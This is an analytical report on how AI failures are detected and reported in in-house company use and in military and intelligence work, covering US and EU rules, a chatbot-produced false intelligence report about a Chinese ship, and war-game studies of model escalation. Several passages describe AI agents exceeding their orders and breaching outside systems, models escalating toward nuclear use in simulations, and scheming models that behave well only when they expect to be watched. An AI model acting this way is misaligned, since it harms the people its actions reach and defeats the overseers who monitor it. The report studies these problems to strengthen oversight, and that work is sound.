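Most AI laws deal mainly with models that companies release. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how American and European rules treat in-house use. One is that companies can't always tell whether the rules apply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party. They also require large developers to assess the risks of using a model "extensively" in-house, but don't define "extensively". A proposed federal law would ban non-compliant releases, but would provide no way to enforce its rules against a model that never left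 the company.

The rules also leave a gap because they call for checks at set times, whereas a company can alter an in-house model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January, then gets new training and tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do far more, but the company wouldn't have to report this if it judged each change too small to matter.

The remaining gap is that regulators can see a product exists when it goes on sale but have no such way to learn about an in-house system. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from in-house use. The state doesn't get the underlying test results, and the law provides no independent check on whether the summaries are accurate. European regulators get a general description of a company's safety procedures, but they receive the detailed reports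 on a model only when it goes on the market.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it, so a 15-day limit could have roughly halved that delay. But the breach might not have counted as a critical safety incident, and the reports go to Californian officials. Kwon and Casper say those officials may pass the reports to other parts of the state government or to the federal government, but don't mention foreign victims.

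The law protects employees who raise concerns if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. This may be more useful against a fault like OpenAI's, since a team there saw signs in May. New York's law has a shorter deadline of 72 hours and requires large developers to register with the state, but it has no comparable protection for employees. It doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

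The federal government has relied on promises. At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord that he called morally binding. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities, work with independent auditors and set up an independent board to oversee the monitoring teams. Much of this had not been done by early December, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026). The companies had promised to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and wanted the board to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027. It is not yet clear how much the auditors will see of in-house models, or whether they will publish their findings.

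On 9 October, after Anthropic reported the visa applications and other cases, the Super Intelligence Force made a firmer demand. This group of senior officials, which Trump had set up days earlier, said AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". But its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, as TVN24 notes, citing Axios. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group held its first formal meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules. It gave itself 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology, or until about 12 February 2027.

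Companies may accept stricter reporting rules. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' test runs back to November 2025. Reporting rules would make victims more likely to hear what such reviews find, but companies can't report breaches they haven't noticed.

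### When the victim can't speak

The companies' record applies only partly to armed forces and intelligence agencies. It shows most clearly that teams don't always learn what other teams have found, and secrecy would probably make this problem worse. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May, and another repaired the damage in July without understanding it. On a classified project, the second team might not be allowed to know what the first had seen.

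The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because the victim announced it. If an agency's model exceeded its orders on a foreign network, the network's owners might well notice, but they would have little reason to think it was an accident and no reason to contact the agency. They might keep quiet to avoid revealing what they had lost. An allied government or another agency could complain in private, which might be enough to get the model stopped.

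Publicity also led to most of the other discoveries. Anthropic reviewed its own tests because OpenAI had published an account of what went wrong. If a similar incident happened on a classified network, officials would have to decide to warn other agencies and suppliers, and could do so only through people with clearance. Without a warning, a second agency might keep using the same model with the same fault.

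Auditing would also be different for classified systems. OpenAI had METR leave some details out of its published report to protect trade secrets, but METR could still publish its main findings and list the questions its investigation hadn't covered. An inspector with a security clearance might get more access than METR did, and more time than its six days. But the inspector's report would go to officials, and outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had acted on it. Laws that require companies to report incidents would help little, because many AI rules exempt military use.

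Armed forces are better placed to notice misalignment in some ways. OpenAI's test launched tens of thousands of agents at once, far more than its staff could watch, whereas an analyst who asks a model for a report on one target will at least read the answer. A military network may also have people watching it around the clock. But governments, too, can be slow to pass on prompt warnings. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email, which had gone to an inbox for tips from the public. The warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

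The delays in the table therefore shouldn't be treated as estimates for classified use. An agency might notice a fault sooner than OpenAI or Anthropic did, but the public might never hear of it. For (b), the most important question is whether someone who can correct the model learns of the fault. OpenAI could lock away the weights of the model behind the Hugging Face attack as soon as it understood what had happened, but a supplier that can't see how an agency uses its model depends on officials to report faults.

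Stan writes that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who handled the dispute with Anthropic, will set up the system through which AI companies warn the US government about breaches and other failures. If officials also used it to warn companies, the companies could learn about faults that appear only on classified networks and check whether their public models share them.

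## Whether armed forces and intelligence agencies catch AI failures

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report written with the help of a chatbot. The report falsely claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on 18 September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It is one of the clearest public examples of an AI failure in classified government work, though the account depends on four unnamed sources.

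### From a ship's manifest to aircraft in the air

The original intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and concerned the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* describes such reports as documents that military officials trust.

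Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to stop the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed service members were getting ready to board when officials reexamined the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits the discovery to more experienced analysts who went back to the underlying information.

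CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference between the two kinds of chatbot may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly "just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". That fits the view that public and classified users share the same models.

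Retellings of CNN's story also differ on who combined the public and secret material. The Indian Express says the analyst gave the chatbot both, whereas Hindustan Times says the chatbot put them together. If the analyst chose the material, the chatbot's only error was misreading it, but if the chatbot chose it, the analyst also needed to check whether anything had been left out.

Armed Americans were about to board a ship belonging to a nuclear-armed rival because of a claim that nobody had properly checked. One source said the report "almost started a war". That may be too strong, since The Maritime Executive thinks a boarding would almost certainly have caused a diplomatic incident, which the two governments could have settled without fighting.

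### Why this wasn't known misalignment

Language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, which people call hallucination. A model that does this while trying to answer the question has made an error. No public evidence suggests that this chatbot had a goal of its own or meant to deceive anyone, so the episode doesn't count as a known case of misalignment.

The boundary with misalignment is blurred, because training can reward confidence that users like. If the chatbot's reasoning showed that it had found no sign of nuclear parts and reported them anyway, the episode would look much more like misalignment. An investigator would need the analyst's prompts, the chatbot's full answers and the material it used, none of which is public.

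The episode is still useful evidence about (b), the chance that a fault goes uncorrected, because the same people have to catch both honest errors and deliberate falsehoods. The final check worked, but several earlier ones failed or didn't exist. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information about which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

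The second use of AI may have made the error harder to catch, since a report in the usual format gives its reader little reason to suspect a chatbot. As an invented example, suppose an analyst and an alert reader each miss a false claim 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in 4% of cases. But if the reader assumes from the familiar format that somebody has already checked the report, and now misses 80% of the false claims that the analyst missed, both miss it in 16% of cases. Adding a second person may therefore add little protection.

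A misaligned model would probably be harder to catch than one that hallucinates. Anyone with the manifest could check a hallucinated claim about cargo, but a misaligned model might mislead its readers by making claims they couldn't check or by leaving out an inconvenient fact.

Several of CNN's sources blamed the pace of work. According to Știrile ProTV, some senior intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, said the tools put pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. Several sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. One said hallucinations had also occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

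### A strike that no check stopped

At the end of February, an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. Checks clearly failed, but it isn't clear what part AI played. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures: someone missed an intelligence analyst's note, and military systems didn't exchange information. The article gives an estimate of 120 children killed. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, says that the strike killed nearly 200 children and adults, and that CNN had found that commanders ignored a warning about badly outdated intelligence.

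Some US senators say that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in the same strike. All these accounts could be true, since software can use an old map that people fail to correct. They point to bad information and missed warnings rather than a model with the wrong goals. A better-connected AI system might have found the analyst's note.

### Rules for weapons, reports and code

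The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Unless an exception applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before troops use it. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere, and retest its software after changes.

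Retesting would help against misalignment, because a new version of a model can have new faults. But the directive wouldn't have covered the ship report, because the chatbot didn't control a weapon and people decided to launch the operation. A system that drafts a list of possible targets for an officer to approve also falls outside the strictest rules. The directive excludes cyber operations altogether, so it doesn't govern the hacking tools that some agencies give to models.

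The directive may change soon, because NSPM-11, a memorandum President Trump signed in June 2026, orders the Pentagon to update it (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The people drafting it don't have an agreed starting point, because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*).

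NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, a Biden administration memorandum. A framework issued under NSM-25 prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. Such a warning might have stopped the ship report much earlier. But NSM-25 was still in place that spring, and because the report also drew on real intelligence, its author could have argued that it wasn't based "solely" on AI. Such a rule also needs to cover reports based partly on AI output, which are probably far more common.

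Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change of memorandum as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising fast adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the new memorandum also aims to ensure that systems in use are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. "Steerable" and "controllable" come close to describing an aligned system, though a model that recognises it is being tested may only appear to have these qualities.

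The Pentagon's January AI strategy also treats rules mainly as obstacles. According to Hindustan Times, Hegseth said it would "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The strategy aims to give all the department's staff leading American models at every classification level. Experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders, with no single standard for verifying the output. One source admitted that there was little clear guidance on how to stop AI-assisted targeting from killing civilians or causing friendly fire.

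Different units may need different standards. A unit that plans fuel deliveries can tolerate errors that a unit choosing targets can't, and local rules leave room to try new methods. But when one unit passes a report to another, the readers need to know what its author checked. The commanders who prepared to stop the Chinese ship evidently thought they could rely on somebody else's work.

The Pentagon has a clearer rule for AI-written software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that treats code written by AI as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI change to a function that matters for safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. If similar rules covered intelligence, analysts would label the claims in a report that came from a chatbot, and officials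 who found an error could find every other report from the same model.

The pressure for speed now also applies to safety checks for some weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September directive on anti-drone weapons. Under the directive, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need.

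Parts of the directive are sensible. Waiting for approval can endanger soldiers under drone attack, and a second identical review may find nothing new. The directive also covers only counter-drone systems and leaves the rules for using them unchanged. But if the Pentagon extended this approach to systems built on language models, much would depend on what counted as a material change, because a supplier's seemingly minor update could alter how a model behaves in a rare situation.

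### Inspectors general and Congress

Inspectors general, the official watchdogs inside government departments, can examine secret records that journalists never see, and they report to Congress. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter in which the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to records on the ship and the Minab strike. The senators also wanted to know whether other serious failures of AI-assisted targeting had gone undisclosed.

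This could produce much better evidence than leaks, but inspectors' powers are limited. By law, a defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations or intelligence, though Congress must be told why. Hegseth has also begun to reorganise the inspector general's office. House Oversight Democrats (2025) quoted experts who called this "a coordinated assault on oversight, accountability, and whistleblowers". The Democrats are in opposition, so they have political reasons to judge it harshly.

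The office has continued to publish some critical work. In May 2026 it released a redacted evaluation of the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. In a letter to Hegseth, Crow and Warren cite that evaluation and describe staff leaving their posts across the department. The evaluation isn't about AI, but the staff who study civilian deaths would be among the first to notice if a model often mistook schools for military buildings.

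Congressional committees can demand documents, question officials in private and withhold money, but they sometimes struggle to get basic information. In autumn 2025, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee published letters asking Hegseth for the orders behind military operations against drug cartels. The earlier letter cited laws that require congressional oversight of such orders. Even with the orders, a committee might not have known to ask about a chatbot that an analyst had used a few days earlier.

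The senators' letter about the ship and the school cites public reports for both cases. That doesn't prove they first learned of the ship from CNN, because they couldn't have quoted a secret briefing. But the timing suggests how much visibility matters. The Minab case left a ruined school, and 46 senators demanded a full investigation in March, according to Capitol Releases. The ship sailed on, and the senators demanded an inquiry into that case only after the leak in September.

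### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't experiment on classified systems, but some have tested ordinary language models in invented international crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of eight countries, each run by a copy of the same model. On each of 14 days, the models chose from a list of actions that included negotiation, trade restrictions, arms purchases, invasion and nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three opening situations, and ran each combination ten times.

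All five models escalated in some runs, often in ways that were hard to predict. Many built up their forces in response to one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. One of the five was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety post-training, and Rivera and colleagues considered it separately because it was so erratic. These models are now very old, so the study is useful mainly for its method.

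*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by having them choose responses to 400 situations written by experts, rather than play a continuing game. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1 recommended more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended more forceful action for the United States and Britain than for China and Russia, a difference that an officer who asked only about American policy could not see.

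More recently, Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated nuclear crises between newer models for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 games, in which they could announce one action and take another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying when commanders want AI mainly for speed.

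The 95% comes from only twenty-one games, in which the models played roles in situations designed to be tense, so it isn't an estimate of how often AI would start a nuclear war. The models may also have treated the games as fiction or recognised them as tests. No armed force is known to let a language model decide on its own whether to launch a nuclear attack. The ship episode, in which a person asked a model a question and others acted on the answer, is closer to how armed forces seem to use these models.

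Escalation in a war game isn't necessarily misalignment either. If a model is told to protect its country's interests and is allowed to use nuclear weapons, it may escalate because it is following those instructions badly rather than pursuing another goal. Escalation would be stronger evidence of misalignment if the model had clear orders to avoid it and secretly disobeyed.

Some evidence also suggests that users can reduce the problem themselves. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused the war game from the 2024 study and added two simple measures that need no technical skill. Escalation fell substantially, and they concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work were premature. Their result suggests that a military's instructions to a model may matter as much as which model it buys. The result is less reassuring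 about a scheming model, which might follow the safer instructions only when it expected to be monitored.

### China, Israel and Europe

Outsiders know even less about AI failures in other countries' armed forces. Evidence about China comes mostly from research papers, patents and procurement notices, which can show what its armed forces want but rarely what they use or how well it works.

Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024) described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. Its developers, some from a leading Chinese military research institute, had adapted an early version of Llama. Meta said that its terms prohibited military use, but it had no practical way to enforce them once the weights were public. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military procurement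 notices that mentioned DeepSeek's models. It couldn't establish whether all the products it found had reached the armed forces.

None of this shows whether Chinese officers catch their systems' mistakes. An incident like the ship episode might never become public in China, where reporters have far less freedom to publish leaks. It would be wrong to infer that Chinese military AI is unusually safe or unusually dangerous.

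Israel's record is more detailed because some of its officers have talked to journalists. For +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that an internal check of several hundred cases found it right about 90% of the time. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database that helped analysts cross-check sources.

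If the 10% error rate had applied to all 37,000 people Lavender listed, about 3,700 would have been listed by mistake. Nobody outside the military can verify that figure. Lavender isn't a chatbot, and a wrong match isn't misalignment. But if the officers are right, the error rate was known and human approval did little to catch the errors. A 20-second review would protect even less against a model that deliberately presented misleading evidence.

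In 2025, The Guardian, +972 and the Israeli site Local Call reported that Israel's signals intelligence unit had developed a language model trained on intercepted Arabic conversations. Ordinary users could not test the model.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same model to hospitals and an army, the Act can cover the civilian product but not the military one. Its duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems therefore won't produce a public record of military failures. National law and the laws of war still apply to armed forces. Britain, which is outside the EU, has published a directive on military AI, JSP 936, that sets out who is responsible for the risks. Outsiders can't learn from such rules how often military AI fails.

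### Few known failures

The small number of public cases could mean that military and intelligence AI rarely fails badly, or that secrecy hides most failures. If *N* serious failures happen and each has a chance *q* of becoming public, the expected number of public cases is:

public cases = N × q

The numbers below are invented.

| Serious failures (*N*) | Chance that each becomes public (*q*) | Expected public cases |
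|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 40 | 5% | 2 |
| 400 | 0.5% | 2 |

An outsider who knew of two failures couldn't tell these situations apart without separate evidence about *q*. More leaks wouldn't necessarily help, because they might mean either that failures had become more common or that staff had become more willing to talk. CNN's source mentioned other hallucinations, which is some reason to think that the ship wasn't the only failure but doesn't indicate how many there were.

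Leaks are also an unrepresentative sample. A story about aircraft and a Chinese ship attracts journalists, while a model that slightly overstates the threat in a thousand reports might never produce an event worth leaking. Strikes that kill people also leave more evidence than near misses do. The public therefore learns more about sudden, dramatic errors than about the slow distortions that a misaligned model might cause.

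Databases of AI incidents share this weakness if they rely on the press. *Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI Amid Calls for Safeguards* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor dated 31 May, classed the Pentagon's plans as a hazard rather than an incident because the article it drew on described no actual harm. That was reasonable on the evidence. But because most or all of the spring had passed by then, the ship episode may already have happened without being reported in any article.

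Public products have the same selection problem, but outsiders can test a public chatbot themselves. They can't repeat an analyst's question on a classified network or ask the model there to explain its answer.

An inspector with full access could estimate the total number of serious failures, including those nobody reported, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose inspectors find 30 failures in official records and 20 through a confidential staff survey, with six appearing on both lists. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 6, or 100, although the lists contain only 44 different failures. The true total would probably be higher, because obvious failures are more likely to appear on both lists, and failures that everyone mistook for correct answers would appear on neither.

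### Officials' case for secrecy and discipline

Defence officials can argue that their systems are safer in some ways because only supervised staff with security clearances can use them. The September instruction on software uses this control by barring developers from putting non-public information into outside AI tools and requiring approved services to let designated officials monitor and audit their use.

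Secrecy can also protect the checks. If the Pentagon published exactly how the chatbot misread the manifest, an enemy might learn how to falsify one and provoke a pointless operation. This is a good reason to keep the technical details secret, but a weaker one to conceal that the failure happened, especially from the model's supplier or another agency that uses the same model.

Supporters of military AI can also argue that refusing to use it has drawbacks. Fortune (2024) describes a project for US intelligence agencies in which AI helped study the Chinese trade in illicit fentanyl using unclassified data, with results far better than people had achieved alone. Human analysts also miss things, and may miss more when tired. A fair judgement of the ship episode would compare AI's error rate with that of human analysts, but there is no public data for this comparison.

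The military sometimes thoroughly investigates dangerous failures that don't involve AI. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's published investigation, which covers the series of problems that led to the accident and the efforts to correct them. This is good evidence that armed forces can learn from failure and share some of what they learn. It is weaker evidence that an intelligence office would do the same after a near miss, which is easier to ignore than a lost aircraft.

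Officials also promise demanding tests for the next generation of weapons. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems, is due to produce an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a 19 October letter from two of the project's leaders, who wrote that the military will use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to keep, and that the new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The letter gave no start date for operational testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had issued further guidance to advance it.

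Exercises are a good way to test whether a drone works in bad weather or survives jamming. They are less suited to finding misalignment, because a system can score well in most exercises and still have a rare fault. If that fault first appears in combat, the failure that reveals it may also cause lasting harm. Buying from several suppliers could help, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted many models because "I need redundancy". A second company's model might have given a different answer about the ship's cargo, but someone would have had to think to query it.

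The argument that discipline helps catch AI failures is strongest for small groups with narrow tasks. It is weaker for the Pentagon as a whole, where TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within about five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Most of that work is unclassified and routine. But because the department wants every employee to experiment with AI, it can't rely on limiting use to a few specialists to keep it safe. Discipline can even make people less cautious when their orders are to move fast.

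The Pentagon could test its argument that military discipline catches AI failures. In exercises, it could plant false claims in AI-assisted reports, some obvious and some subtle, and record whether the analyst, a supervisor, the commander or nobody caught them. It could then publish how many false claims got past each stage while keeping the details classified. If analysts caught nearly all of them before a report left the office, outsiders could weigh that result as evidence for the Pentagon's argument.
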